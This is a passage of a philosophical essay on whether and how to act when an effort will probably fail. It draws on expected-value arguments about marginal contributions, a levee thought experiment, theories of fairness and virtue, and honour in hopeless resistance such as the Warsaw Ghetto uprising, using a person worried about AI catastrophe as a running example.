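Hermione could reasonably hope to stop the bullying, but Ines thinks catastrophe is 60% likely whatever she does. If only the result can excuse her, she is 60% likely to end up at fault, and so is everybody else alive. The verdict would be the same for a researcher who worked for thirty years to prevent the disaster, the executive who caused it, and a shepherd who had never heard of AI. If humanity survived, all three would be excused. This standard is useless for judging these people because it treats them all alike, and it doesn't help Ines decide what to do because her verdict hardly depends on her actions.

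Heroic responsibility works no better for everyday harms. One participant in Dixon-Luinenburg's discussion calculated that a person with heroic responsibility lets about 1.8 people die every second, which puts her at fault for some 52,000 deaths during a night's sleep. The participant didn't mean this as a reason to despair. They argued that this kind of responsibility, unlike an ordinary job, can't be completed, so a person should save as many people as possible, starting with those who are easiest to save.

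Part of the problem is the word "heroic". Most people admire heroes for doing more than duty requires. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning good but not obligatory. Harry also admires these acts, but he treats them as obligatory. Without some limit on how much a person must sacrifice, everyone always falls short of that obligation.

Other writers treat heroic responsibility as a way of thinking rather than a verdict. Applied Sentience's *Moral Heroism, Pt 2* (2015) offers mental habits for making more heroically responsible decisions. In its account, a person weighs her values and expert advice to judge whether helping would be an especially good use of her time or money, and acting on her conclusion makes her heroic. This version lets her consider a problem and decline to take it on. One of the habits is to think of yourself as a hero, which fits badly with Yudkowsky's later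 refusal to make the catastrophe a story about himself.

Another proposal was to call the attitude "initiative". A person with initiative who doesn't know how to solve a problem looks for a way instead of concluding that they can do nothing. In one example, a company's departments pass a problem around because it belongs to nobody. An intern in the legal department notices this and tells each department head that they need to decide who will deal with it. She sees that getting somebody to own the problem is the next useful step, and she doesn't have to solve it herself or feel guilty about it to take that step.

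Heroic responsibility still makes sense as a habit when success is unlikely, because there may be a useful next step at any odds. It also suits people with very different abilities. *path to victory*, an essay about tackling a problem without central coordination, suggests that very few people or groups can take heroic responsibility for the whole problem. Far more people can take responsibility for a part, such as one report, one safety test or one patient's dose, and see it through without being reminded. A defender who answered Dai likewise wanted people to take ultimate responsibility for the biggest thing they can manage, which for most people is much smaller than the fate of the world.

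The habit corrects the failing of stopping as soon as one has done what other people would accept as enough. Some critics would call the habit only ordinary diligence, or consequentialism under a grander name, but a theory of right action doesn't correct that failing by itself. The wealthy person with winter depression may have known that results matter and still stopped too soon.

Suppose Ines writes to her member of parliament about AI and hears nothing for two months. If she thinks the letter fulfilled her duty, she will stop there. If she follows the rule of blame, she will lie awake believing the silence is her fault. If she has the habit, she will ask whether anything else is worth doing. She might ring the member's office, or ask the pharmacists' professional body whether it plans to comment on a proposed law. She might also find that the remaining steps would take far more than her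 four hours a week and achieve very little, and spend the time on something else.

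## Doing one's part when it will probably not be enough

Most of what Ines could do with her four hours would be a small part of a large effort. Thousands of people could write to the same member of parliament or give money to the same campaign, and the campaign will almost certainly end the same way with or without her. If that is a good reason for Ines to stay out, it is an equally good reason for everyone else, and if everyone acted on it, an effort that might have worked would never begin.

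Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a person has reason to contribute when her contribution will probably make no difference, mostly using examples from elections, pollution and meat-eating. Some say she does because her contribution has a small chance of tipping the result. Others look for a reason that holds even when it has no such chance.

### A small chance of a large effect

In *Correspondence*, a letter to a philosophy journal, Derek Parfit (1981) disputed the claim that people trying to do the most good should ignore very small chances. He considered an American presidential election in which one candidate would govern better, and borrowed an estimate that a single vote has one chance in 100 million of deciding the result. Because the country had about 200 million people, the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate is twice what the average American would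 gain from that candidate winning. If voting costs a person the equivalent of $20, it is worthwhile as long as the better candidate would be worth more than $10 to the average American.

Few people would call a nuclear engineer irrational for worrying about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even though it may be silly to worry about the same chance of killing one. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) added that small risks also matter when people take them often. If each of many reactor parts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on any given day, engineers who ignore all such chances will soon have a disaster.

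Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses the same reasoning against buying factory-farmed chicken. He assumes that a chicken's suffering on the farm outweighs a shopper's pleasure in eating it. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold about 25. If 67 people buy a chicken today, he orders two crates, as he would have for 66, so no single shopper changed anything. If exactly 75 people buy one, any one of them could have prevented the order for a third crate by not buying. A shopper who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, which averages out to one chicken, and the average would be the same for any crate size.

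It cancels out only because she doesn't know the total. Kagan imagines a phone call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who prove to him that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. His purchase then does no harm, and he accepts that his argument no longer counts against it. Someone who expects a joint effort to fall far short is in a similar position, although her information is less reliable than his.

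Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this appeal to expected consequences doesn't solve the problem. One difficulty is slack. If a wholesaler throws away a tenth of its stock every week, one missing sale will usually just add to the waste without changing what the wholesaler orders from farmers, so the shopper's chance of sparing a crate may be well below 1 in 25. A campaign aimed at ministers who have already decided faces the same difficulty, because a few more letters won't change the decision.

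### Five hundred and one shovels

Suppose a town can save its levee only if at least 501 people come and shovel sand. If the levee fails, thirty people in the nursing home below it will drown. The warden has asked 1,001 residents to help, and one of them, Lena, is deciding whether to go. Her help will make the difference only if exactly 500 of the other 1,000 come. The numbers in this hypothetical example are not Parfit's or Kagan's.

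If each of the 1,000 others comes independently with probability *p*, the chance that exactly 500 come is C × *p*⁵⁰⁰ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, where C is the number of ways to pick 500 of them.

| What Lena believes about the others | Chance the levee holds if she comes | Chance that she decides it | Lives she saves on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each comes with probability 0.5 | 51% | 2.5% | 0.76 |
| Each comes with probability 0.4 | 1 in 10 billion | 3 in 100 billion | about a billionth |
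| 90% sure it is 0.4, 10% sure it is 0.5 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.08 |

In the first case, Lena gives up a night's sleep to save an expected three-quarters of a life, and she should obviously go. In the second, her neighbours are only slightly less willing, but her chance of being needed is about 700 million times smaller. It would be just as small if each neighbour came with probability 0.6, because the levee would then almost certainly hold without her. The tipping argument is strongest when the outcome is close and very weak when either defeat or victory is nearly certain.

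The third case is closer to real life. Lena still thinks the levee has about a 95% chance of failing, but she allows that she may have misjudged her neighbours, and this gives her a 1 in 400 chance of deciding the result. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that they are more willing to help than she thinks. Real crowds are also less predictable than a thousand independent coin tosses, since one alarming message from the warden could bring out half the town. Parfit warned in a note to his letter that a voter's chance is difficult to estimate, and that people shouldn't assume every pattern of votes is equally likely.

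One person's effort is more likely to matter when partial success is possible. Suppose the levee has no single critical height, and each additional twenty volunteers save one more house. Lena then has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing a group of twenty, whether she expects 400 people or 600. On average she saves a twentieth of a house, even if most of the town floods.

The argument can also work in theory if the stake is enormous. If the levee protected all eight billion people on Earth, a chance of 3 in 100 billion of saving them would be worth about a quarter of a life in expectation. Parfit would count that chance, since he thinks no chance is too small to count when the stakes are very high, but others would ignore it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses proposals to disregard very improbable possibilities, which would solve a number of stubborn problems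 about risk. Lena has a more practical reason for doubt. The chance that her car blocks the lorry bringing the sand is much greater than 3 in 100 billion, so at those odds she can't tell whether her coming helps or hurts.

Suppose she could instead spend the night driving one resident of the nursing home to safety. That saves a life if the levee fails, so the expected benefit is about half a life in the first case, less than from shovelling, and 0.95 of a life in the third, about twelve times as much as from shovelling. If she has good reason to expect the levee to fail, she may do the most for the people in the nursing home by leaving the levee to others.

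### Whether small shares are anybody's duty

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, went through a series of moral principles and concluded that none obliges an individual to cut her own greenhouse gas emissions. His main example is a Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car, taken for fun. The drive doesn't seem to harm anyone, because the climate will change just as much without it.

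The Blog of the APA's *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2016) sets out one version of the reasoning. Suppose a flood made worse by climate change injures somebody in thirty-five years. On this version, to hold one driver causally responsible, you would have to show that her emissions were both necessary and sufficient for the injury. They were neither, since the flood would have happened without them and they couldn't have produced it alone. But hardly anything passes such a strict test. A dropped match isn't sufficient for a forest fire, which also needs dry wood and air, and people still blame the camper who dropped it. It is more reasonable to require only that her emissions were necessary, but they weren't, unless her trip happened to cross some threshold.

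In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong argues only that people have no duty to skip the drive. He allows that skipping it may be morally better, that people who skip it deserve praise, and that it may even be right to condemn wasteful driving in public. He would rather people pressed their governments to act. That is sensible advice about the climate, but a person who presses her government is one voice among millions, so the same doubt applies to whether she has a duty to do that. If he is right, Ines's letters may be praiseworthy but not required.

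### Helping without making the difference

If saving a levee takes 501 people and 600 help, none of them makes the difference, but it would be odd to tell them that none of them helped. Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a supporter of Hillary Clinton who thinks of her vote as real progress towards electing Clinton. When told that one vote won't change the result, the supporter says instead that voting is her duty or a way of expressing support. Nefsky thinks her first thought was correct, because an act can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens.

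Nefsky needs to distinguish helping from merely joining in. On her account, an act can help if, at the time, the result might still fail to come about at least partly because too few people act that way. In an example from Parfit, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, filling it. The cart will be driven to a thousand wounded men in the desert, so each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint. A latecomer arrives with one more pint, but if he pours it in, a pint runs down the drain. He would not be helping, because the cart already holds all the water it can carry. If there had been only a hundred pints in it when he arrived, he would have been helping, even if no man could notice the difference his pint made.

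Kagan argues that if many small effects add up to a perceptible one, at least one of them must be perceptible. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each adding a tiny current. If the victim says he is not in pain with every switch off and says he is with every switch on, his answer must change at some switch. At least one switch therefore changes how he feels, and anyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one. Nefsky objects that there may be no precise fact about where the change occurs, in which case an expected-value calculation has no exact tipping point to use.

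For an effort that is likely to fail, her account works better than the tipping argument. If the levee fails tonight, it will be because there were too few shovels, so Lena's shovel isn't superfluous until the water is over the top and success is no longer possible.

James Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that Nefsky's account goes wrong in some cases, which casts doubt on whether we ever have a reason to help in her sense. He adds that if we do have a reason to act when we can't make a difference, it isn't the one Nefsky gives. Someone might doubt her account because, if the thirty residents will drown or survive regardless of what Lena does, telling her she "helped" seems to describe her part in what happened without giving her a reason to act.

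Even if helping in Nefsky's sense gives Lena a reason to shovel, she needs to know how strong that reason is. Shovelling helps in this sense whether the levee has a 50% or a 5% chance of holding, but she should be far more willing to give up the chance to drive to safety if it is 50%. Any theory of helping has to make the reason stronger the more good the act can be expected to do, which means the small probabilities matter again.

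### Fairness to the people who come

By midnight 300 people are on the levee, and Lena can see their torches from her window. She is being unfair to them in one obvious way, because they are losing a night's sleep to protect her town while she lies in bed.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the usual account of the duty to do one's part in a 1955 paper. When people accept limits on their freedom for the sake of a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. This explains why people whose homes stay dry behind a levee owe something to those who built it. The account fits badly when the levee fails, because a woman whose house is under water has received nothing to repay. Her neighbours did give her a chance of staying dry, and they worked as hard as they would have if the levee had held. But if that chance was only 5%, she owes them less than she would if they had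 kept her house dry.

Robert Nozick doubted in 1974 that benefits create such debts. He imagined neighbours who take turns spending a day running a public address system to entertain everyone. He thought that someone who had sometimes enjoyed listening, but had never agreed to the scheme, did not have to give up a day when their turn came. Lena has a weaker case for refusing than his listener because she badly wants the levee to hold and would have asked for it if nobody had thought of it. Ines likewise wants other people to prevent an AI catastrophe, so she can hardly say that they forced their work on her.

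Parfit also proposed that if members of a group could together benefit people by acting in some way, each of them ought to do so, provided that each believes enough of the others will. Lena expects about 400 to act, which isn't enough, so the principle doesn't apply to her. Parfit included this condition so that people wouldn't waste effort on joint projects that won't happen, but it means the principle offers no guidance in exactly the cases where somebody expects defeat.

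If nobody else comes, there is nobody for Lena to be unfair to. Fairness can even limit what she owes when other people shirk. Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that a person's duty to help others shouldn't grow because someone else has failed to do their share. This spares Ines from having to do the work of everyone who has never thought about AI. The principle is harder to accept when the people in danger are nearby. If two strangers find two children drowning in a pond and one walks away, it would be wrong for the other to save one child and leave the second because she has done her half.

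Someone who goes to the levee out of fairness, because her neighbours there are cold and tired, is at least thinking about them and not about how she will look in the morning. But if she could have driven a resident to safety instead, she has put fairness to her neighbours ahead of that resident's life.

### What everyone could will

Immanuel Kant proposed testing the principle behind an act by asking whether you could will that everyone act on it. A resident who stays in bed may be following the principle "I leave joint work to others when my own share is too small to matter." In a town of a thousand every share is small, so if everyone followed this principle, nobody would do the work. He can leave it to others only because most of them don't follow the same principle.

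The test "what if everyone did that?" doesn't depend on whether one person's act changes the result, so Kagan sets it aside. As a consequentialist, he wants to judge an act by its own likely results, and one man's staying in bed doesn't have the same results as everyone's staying in bed. Skjerve and Lavik (2019) think the test misses the point for a different reason. They argue that people want others to pollute less because pollution does harm, not because the polluter's principle fails to generalise. But they doubt that Sinnott-Armstrong has shown that the principle behind his Sunday drive passes the test.

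The resident can also refine his principle to "I leave efforts that would fail even with my help, and do something more useful." Whether everyone could follow this rule depends on why the effort would fail. If the river is already above the highest point the town could build to, everyone should leave the levee. But if the only obstacle is that each resident expects the others to stay in bed, the rule leads everyone to abandon a levee they could have saved. A treaty that fails because every government expects the others not to sign is like the second case. So before Ines treats a campaign as hopeless, she should ask how much of the hopelessness comes from people like her having reached the same conclusion.

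Under a crude version of Kant's test, a man should keep shovelling at the levee until dawn even if nobody else turns up, because it would be good if everyone did. A better principle takes account of what other people are doing: he should go to the levee when enough people may come, and otherwise help people leave. This principle doesn't require useless work, but to apply it he has to estimate whether enough people may come. Someone who keeps shovelling alone so that he can say he, at least, followed the right rule could be accused of caring about his own record.

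### People who reason alike

Kant's question is hypothetical, but a related argument is about what others will actually do. If some of Lena's neighbours reason as she does from the same evidence, they will probably reach the same decision. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called choosing on this basis superrationality.

Suppose that 200 of the other 1,000 residents think exactly as Lena does, so they will come if she comes and stay in bed if she does. The other 800 each come with probability 0.4, as before. If Lena's group comes, the levee needs 300 of those 800 and holds about 93% of the time. If her group stays away, it needs 501 of them and almost never holds. The group's shared decision therefore usually determines whether the town is saved, even though Lena's decision, considered alone, would almost certainly change nothing.

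Philosophers disagree about whether she may count it that way. Causal decision theorists say she should count only what her choice brings about, and her getting out of bed doesn't cause anyone else to do so. If identical twins tend to pack the same things, a woman who finds an umbrella in her suitcase learns that her sister probably packed one too, but taking it out won't change what her sister packed. Hofstadter's defenders reply that Lena's case is different because she and her group are following the same reasoning, so she can't reach one answer while they reach another. Yudkowsky and Soares have defended a similar decision theory, in which a person chooses as if she were deciding what every instance of her reasoning will do.

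Even on their view, Lena needs to know how many people reason as she does. With twenty such neighbours instead of 200, the levee has only about a one in a hundred million chance of holding if they all come. Neighbours who share her politics may still decide differently tonight because of a bad back or an early shift. If 201 people do share her decision, she also has to count 201 lost nights, not just her own. And if she would be the only person to come, nobody else is choosing as she does, so the argument gives her no further reason to go.

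### Habits that don't wait for other people

In *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists* (2007), Dale Jamieson argues that the people most concerned with results should sometimes stop calculating them. Environmental damage comes from billions of small acts. If each person limits her pollution only when she expects others to do the same, everyone has a reason to wait and an excuse to give up. Jamieson thinks the results will be best if people generally don't let their behaviour depend on what others do, and that stable virtues are a good way to achieve this. A person with such a virtue acts from habit and character, although she can still deliberate.

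In Lena's town this would mean residents who come whenever the warden rings. Six hundred of them would save the levee every time, whereas a thousand people who first calculated whether their help would matter might all stay at home. Residents with this habit would come even on a night when nobody else did, because the habit doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. But it is harder to justify if nobody else will ever acquire it, because Jamieson recommends the virtues for their results, and Lena can't save the levee by shovelling alone.

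Critics have raised other objections to his proposal. Some doubt that people can have virtues so indifferent to what others do. They also argue that such virtues would spread too slowly to prevent climate change, and that fixed habits are poorly suited to a problem whose science is uncertain. Slow spread would be a more serious problem for a catastrophe that might arrive within a decade. Dieveney (2024), in *The Utilitarian's Global Warming Problem*, agrees that Jamieson's virtues fall short, and wants utilitarians to rely on social identity instead. The general idea is plausible enough, though it requires a group with other members. People who think of themselves as members of a volunteer fire brigade go out at night without working out whether the brigade could manage without them.

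Jamieson suggests in a note that cooperativeness may be a neglected virtue. It would help more at the levee than persistence alone, because a cooperative person looks for ways to get others to join. She might spend the first hour knocking on doors. If thirty people come who would otherwise have stayed in bed, she has contributed thirty times as much labor as she could have by shoveling herself.

### Protest that won't work

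In another note, Jamieson recalls C. S. Lewis's remark that someone about to be swept over a waterfall doesn't have to sing praises to the river gods. A person who can't change what will happen to him can still decline to approve of it.

Thomas Hill's 1979 essay "Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence" asks what could be good about denouncing a serious injustice when the denunciation will achieve nothing. Hill answers that it can be a way to dissociate oneself from evil. Suppose a town council votes to drive out a family because of its religion, and every councillor but one raises a hand. If the last councillor says nothing, people will reasonably assume she went along with it. If she stands up and calls the vote a disgrace, she dissociates herself from it, even if the family leaves the next day. She can do this even if nobody joins her, and her protest may mean more when she is alone, because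 without it the council would look unanimous.

This explains less about disasters that nobody intends, since Lena can't dissociate herself from a river. Jamieson admires Hill's essay but points out that it mostly concerns plainly malevolent acts, whereas the acts that damage the climate look innocent. AI falls somewhere in between. The companies aren't trying to kill anyone, but Ines can still object to their decision if she thinks they are taking an intolerable risk with other people's lives.

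Hill's protester is also the most open to the clean-hands objection, that she cares more about staying pure than about the victims. A clear conscience doesn't help the thirty people in the nursing home. Skjerve and Lavik's complaint about appeals to virtue applies here too, since preventing harm is the reason most people want others to act.

To tell whether a protester is concerned for the victims or for her own reputation, we can ask what she would do if silence helped the victims more. Suppose the councillor is secretly sheltering the family in her attic, and a speech would bring the police to her door. If she cares about the family, she will vote with the others and let people despise her. If she makes the speech anyway, she protects her reputation and puts the family in danger. Hill's title covers the first choice too, since a calculated silence can come from the same concern as a protest.

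The objection is much weaker where no such conflict exists. A man who refuses to laugh at a cruel joke about his dead friend can't help the friend, but he is being loyal to him, and nobody would normally say he is preoccupied with his own purity. The councillor's protest can be loyal in the same way when the family is already on the road, but she would be wrong to think it had helped them as much as a place to stay would have.

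### What a failed effort leaves behind

Suppose 400 people come to shovel sand at the levee, and it fails at dawn. In one version, the water destroys everything it would have destroyed at midnight. In another, the extra sand holds the water back for two hours, long enough for ambulances to take eleven people out of the nursing home. The levee fails in both versions, but in the second the shovellers have helped to save those people.

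Effort can do some good even when it doesn't change the final result. If only a hundred of Parfit's thousand volunteers pour in their pints, each wounded man still drinks a tenth of a pint. A campaign that loses a vote may leave a draft law that the next government picks up, or forty volunteers who now know how a committee works. People who call such efforts futile often compare the result with what the campaign asked for instead of with what would have happened without it.

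Even if humanity goes extinct and nobody is left to use the draft law, a failed campaign can still do good by delaying the extinction. Delaying the death of eight billion people by a single day would give them about 22 million years of life in total, as much as 300,000 whole lifetimes. An effort achieves nothing only if it neither prevents nor delays the disaster and helps nobody in the meantime. Some efforts do fail that completely, and others leave people worse off. For example, the families of the nursing home residents may have seen the torches on the levee and decided that they didn't need to fetch their relatives.

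Ines may have to choose between two campaigns she expects to fail. One asks parliament for a complete ban on building superintelligence and will dissolve if it loses the vote. The other asks for government inspections, and in the meantime trains volunteers to read the companies' safety reports and publish the errors they find. If she thinks their chances are about equal and success would be worth about the same, she should join the second, since the volunteers can keep reading the reports even if the campaign fails. She should join the first if she thinks a ban would prevent the catastrophe and inspections wouldn't, provided the ban has a real chance of passing.

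## Honour when defeat is expected

Nobody at Lena's levee has to hurt anyone, but people who take up arms without hope of winning kill others and often get more of their own side killed too. Yet many people admire some of these fights more than most victories. If that admiration is justified, something other than the prospect of winning made those fights honourable.

Philosophers who write about self-defence and war often accept a *success condition*, which permits harmful resistance only if it has a reasonable chance of succeeding. Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, takes "reasonable" to mean roughly "not very low". His subject is Ukraine's resistance to Russia, and he notes that international law contains no such condition. The condition can also seem to favour bullies, because the stronger an attacker is, the less his victim may resist. Lang replies that officers order soldiers to fight,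 and a soldier's life is as precious as anyone else's, so a government shouldn't sacrifice it for nothing. Civilians also die, and a hopeless defence may kill more of them than surrender would.

### What the ghetto fighters said

The Warsaw Ghetto uprising is the hardest case for the condition. In the summer of 1942, German forces deported more than 250,000 Jews from the ghetto, most of them to the death camp at Treblinka. When the Germans returned in April 1943 to empty it, several hundred poorly armed fighters attacked them. Yad Vashem's *Fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto* explains that the remaining Jews knew the Germans would murder them and decided to resist to the last man.

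On the fifth day of the Warsaw ghetto uprising, its commander, Mordecai Anielewicz, wrote to his comrade Yitzhak Zuckerman. In the letter (*The Last Letter From Ghetto Revolt Commander Mordecai Anielewicz, Warsaw*, 1943), he expected only a few of the Jews in the ghetto to hold out and the rest to die sooner or later. He asked urgently for grenades, rifles, machine guns and explosives, because short-range weapons were of little use. A radio report about the fighting had encouraged him because it meant people outside the walls remembered those inside. He wrote that Jewish armed resistance and revenge were now facts, and that the dream of his life had come true.

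Zuckerman and another leader, Zivia Lubetkin, survived and later testified at the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the genocide. Yad Vashem's *Armed Resistance in Krakow and Bialystok* quotes both. Zuckerman said that the younger and braver Jews couldn't abandon the old and the sick to be taken to Treblinka. He had travelled to Kraków to rescue what he could, "if not life itself - at least our honour". Lubetkin said the fighters knew they had no chance of winning in battle, but believed that the Germans would ultimately lose because the Jews stood for justice and humanity.

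The fighters therefore had several aims, including revenge, loyalty to people who couldn't fight, and being remembered. They could achieve some of these even though they expected to die. But if only saving lives counts, they had almost no chance of success, and the success condition seems to forbid what they did.

### Defending honour instead of life

The philosopher Daniel Statman found this conclusion shocking, and in 2008 proposed a way to avoid it. He argued that whether resistance succeeds depends on its goal, and that the fighters' goal was to defend their honour. An aggressor who overpowers people treats them as objects to be used. By resisting, they show him, themselves and anyone watching that they are more than that. Such resistance succeeds even if everyone who takes part dies, so it meets the success condition.

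Hereth (2022), in *Honorable Survivors*, quotes Statman's reasons for speaking of honour rather than dignity. Many people think human dignity can't be lost, in which case nobody needs to defend it. Honour is more fragile because, in Statman's view, a person's worth depends in some real sense on the judgement of others in her society.

One objection is that honour matters too little to justify killing. Bowen's *Necessity and Liability* discusses a case in which a man is about to murder a woman, who can either leave safely and call the police or stay and kill him. Bowen thinks she might be permitted to break his leg to defend her honour, but not to kill him. He then asks how much of the harm of killing him her honour would justify. Someone might give up a month of life to avoid a broken leg. By that measure, her honour could justify taking a month of his life, but the remaining harm is as bad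 as killing him a month from now, so almost all of the harm is still unjustified.

Statman argues that the seriousness of a threat to honour depends on the physical threat behind it, so a victim facing death may kill. Helen Frowe is otherwise sympathetic to his idea, but she thinks being treated as someone it is permissible to kill is less bad than being killed. In Bowen's example, a bigot flicks a woman's ear because he thinks her race makes her inferior, and the insult is worse than the injury. It is hard to say how these comparisons apply to Warsaw, where the contempt was as extreme as the violence. But it would be strange if a fighter's right to shoot a guard who was driving children onto a train depended on exactly how much the fighter's honour mattered.

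The account may also license reckless resistance. Statman first says that determined resistance *necessarily* succeeds in reaffirming honour, and later softens this to "almost necessarily". A success condition that every brave act meets doesn't restrain anybody. Suppose a prisoner throws a grenade into a crowded hut to kill one guard, and it also kills ten other prisoners. He has shown that he isn't a passive object, so he has succeeded in Statman's sense. A defender can reply that the prisoner still did wrong, because other rules protect bystanders. That is true, but then those rules provide the restraint that the success condition was meant to provide, and the appeal to honour adds nothing to them.

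Bowen finds that the appeal to honour is also too loose about when a person may fight back. If an attack violates a person's honour as soon as it begins, then fighting back restores honour that she has already lost, and she could do that the next day. A woman who met her attacker in a bar on Tuesday could break his wrist for what he did on Monday. Statman accepts that acts to restore honour can come later. Frowe tries to rule them out by arguing that the threat to honour ends when the physical threat does. Bowen replies that resisting late in an attack would then count for less than resisting early, because less of the attack would remain, and he finds this absurd.

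A person can also affirm her honour without hurting anyone. Bowen points to Gandhi's followers, who peacefully faced the brutality of British soldiers during the Salt March of 1930. Statman replies that Gandhi was safe from humiliation because he had already stopped caring about honour, not because he was nonviolent. But if people can stop caring about honour, Bowen can say that they should do so before they kill for it.

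### The people who didn't fight

Hereth turns this last point into a dilemma. If the Jews of Warsaw would have kept their honour without fighting, killing wasn't necessary to defend it, and Statman's justification fails. If they would have lost it, then so did the millions who died without fighting and every victim of rape who didn't hit back. Hereth finds that conclusion repugnant because it implies that such people ought to feel shame.

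A defender of Statman might say that fighting is only one of several ways to keep one's honour. People who didn't fight could then have kept theirs too, but Statman would still face the first side of the dilemma. The fighters would have had harmless alternatives, and the usual rule is that a defender must choose the least harmful means that works. Mordecai Tenenbaum, who led the resistance in the Białystok ghetto, also built up a secret archive there. Helpers hid it in sealed metal containers, and most of it was found after the war. If honour requires only that people refuse to be treated as nothing, building the archive met that requirement without harming anyone.

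Marek Edelman, one of the commanders in Warsaw, rejected the idea that the fighters had died better than the others. He told the journalist Hanna Krall in the 1970s that it was much easier to die shooting than to go quietly to one's death, as those on the trains had done. He was better placed to judge this than any philosopher, and his remark counts heavily against the view that only the fighters kept their honour.

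The puzzle disappears if the success condition doesn't apply to victims. In *On Disproportionate Force and Fighting in Vain*, Øverland (2011) argues that people may sometimes fight guilty aggressors even with little or no hope of defeating them. He thinks this is permissible because the aggressors have a reduced claim to protection, and that the victim's interest in her honour plays at most a very minor role. If he is right, a guard at Treblinka had no valid complaint against a prisoner who shot him, even if the shot saved nobody. Øverland also doubts that victims need to fire a few futile shots to save their honour, because he thinks honour depends on their attitude to what is coming. Statman himself was more confident that the puzzle existed than that he had solved it.

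Øverland's explanation seems better to me than Statman's because it separates two questions that the appeal to honour treats as one: whether the fighters were permitted to kill and whether they acted honourably. They were permitted to kill because the people they shot were guilty, but that doesn't show that they acted honourably, since shooting a guilty man can also be spiteful or stupid. Øverland's explanation also accounts for why the success condition matters more in war than in private self-defence. Wars kill innocent people and soldiers who bear little blame, and who therefore haven't lost their claim to protection.

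### Who pays for a last stand

The hardest question about the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising concerns the harm it could cause other people. Surrender would not have saved the ghetto, since the Germans intended to kill everyone in it, but an uprising could still deprive people of months of life or a chance to survive in hiding. Some rabbis have criticised the uprising on moral grounds, and *Moral considerations relating to criticism of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* compares their criticism with just war theory.

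Resistance groups in other ghettos argued about these costs at the time. Statman, writing about Warsaw, quotes a leader of the Jewish resistance as saying that they fought for "three lines in history". Yad Vashem traces the phrase to Aharon Liebeskind in Kraków, who used it at a Sabbath dinner in November 1942. His group expected the Germans to punish the whole ghetto for any attack launched from inside it, so they moved their operations out and disguised them, giving up recognition to protect the people in the ghetto. On 22 December they attacked cafés full of German officers, killing an estimated seven to twelve in one of them. They also hung a Polish flag on a bridge and laid a wreath at the statue of a Polish poet, and many Poles in the city credited their own underground.

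In Białystok the underground decided to fight only if the Germans meant to destroy the whole ghetto, partly because it was short of weapons. In February 1943 the Germans took 10,000 people away and shot another 900, and nobody fought back. One resident asked bitterly where the rebels were, and whether this was how they defended "our honor and our lives".

When the leaders met later that month, Herschel Rosental wanted to fight inside the ghetto and add a chapter of honour to the history of Jewish Białystok. Sarah Kopinski answered that they had lost their honour long ago, and that staying alive mattered more than killing five Germans. She thought 40% or 50% of their group might survive in the forest, and that this would be their honour. Another member, Chaim Rudner, saw no sense in talking about honour and wanted everyone to save himself as best he could.

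Kopinski's plan would probably have saved more of the fighters. But the old and the sick couldn't live in a forest, and Zuckerman stayed in Warsaw for their sake. In August about 200 fighters rose against the final deportation. They had counted on at least some residents joining them, but thousands obeyed the German order, led by the head of the Jewish council, who had believed until the day before that the ghetto's factories would save it. Most of the fighting was over within hours.

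### The archer and the charioteer

Older writers asked how to judge an act that may fail, without starting from what it achieves for honour. In Cicero's *On Ends* (45 BC), a speaker defends the Stoics, who held that virtue is the only true good. He compares a good life to an archer's work. The archer's ultimate purpose is to do everything he can to hit the target. Hitting it is something to choose, but his happiness does not depend on it. He has not failed as an archer if he aims well and a gust of wind blows the arrow off course.

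The standard of doing "everything he can" is stricter than it first appears, because it includes what the archer does long before he shoots. An archer who never practised, or who chose a difficult shot to impress his friends when he could have walked closer, hasn't met it. If the target is out of range, shooting beautifully towards it isn't doing his best.

Plutarch, who disliked the Stoics, thought it was close to nonsense to say that an archer shoots for the sake of doing everything possible to hit the target. If a wolf is running at a child, the archer should want the wolf dead, and it would be strange for him to be content with his technique if the child died. The Stoics answered that life and health are worth choosing even though they aren't strictly good. Few people now would accept that the child's death isn't bad. But one can still agree with the Stoics that the archer did well, while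 thinking that the death is terrible and that he has every reason to grieve.

The *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture, opens on a battlefield, where the warrior Arjuna sees relatives and teachers in the opposing army and puts down his bow. He can't see how victory could be worth killing them, and this troubles him more than the prospect of defeat. His charioteer, the god Krishna, tells him that he has a right to his action but never to its fruits, or results, and that he shouldn't act for their sake or become attached to inaction. The warning about inaction matters to anyone who expects to fail, because a person who gives up when her work seems futile is still basing her choice on results.

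The difficulty is that the fruits of a battle include deaths. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has sided with Arjuna, holding that he was right to consider what his fighting would do and his own part in it. In the larger epic that contains the *Gita*, Arjuna's side wins, but the war leaves few alive to enjoy the peace. Gandhi, who loved the book, read the battle as a struggle within a person and did not think the book justified killing.

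Krishna's advice is easier to accept if "fruits" means what the person acting gets out of it, such as victory, wealth or praise. A doctor in a plague ward can follow this version. She cares very much whether her patients live, but she doesn't need them to live to feel that her day was worthwhile. Some verses support this reading, such as the one where Krishna tells Arjuna to act with a view to holding the world together, which Arjuna could hardly do without considering results. Other verses fit it badly. Krishna also warns Arjuna that people will tell of his disgrace if he leaves the field, which appeals to the kind of fruit Arjuna is supposed to ignore.

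The advice also works best for someone who already knows her duty. Arjuna was born a warrior, and Krishna tells him to do a warrior's work. Ines has no such role in preventing an AI catastrophe. The *Gita* could help her write her letters without fretting over the replies, but it doesn't help her decide whether to write them.

### Tolkien on courage and pride

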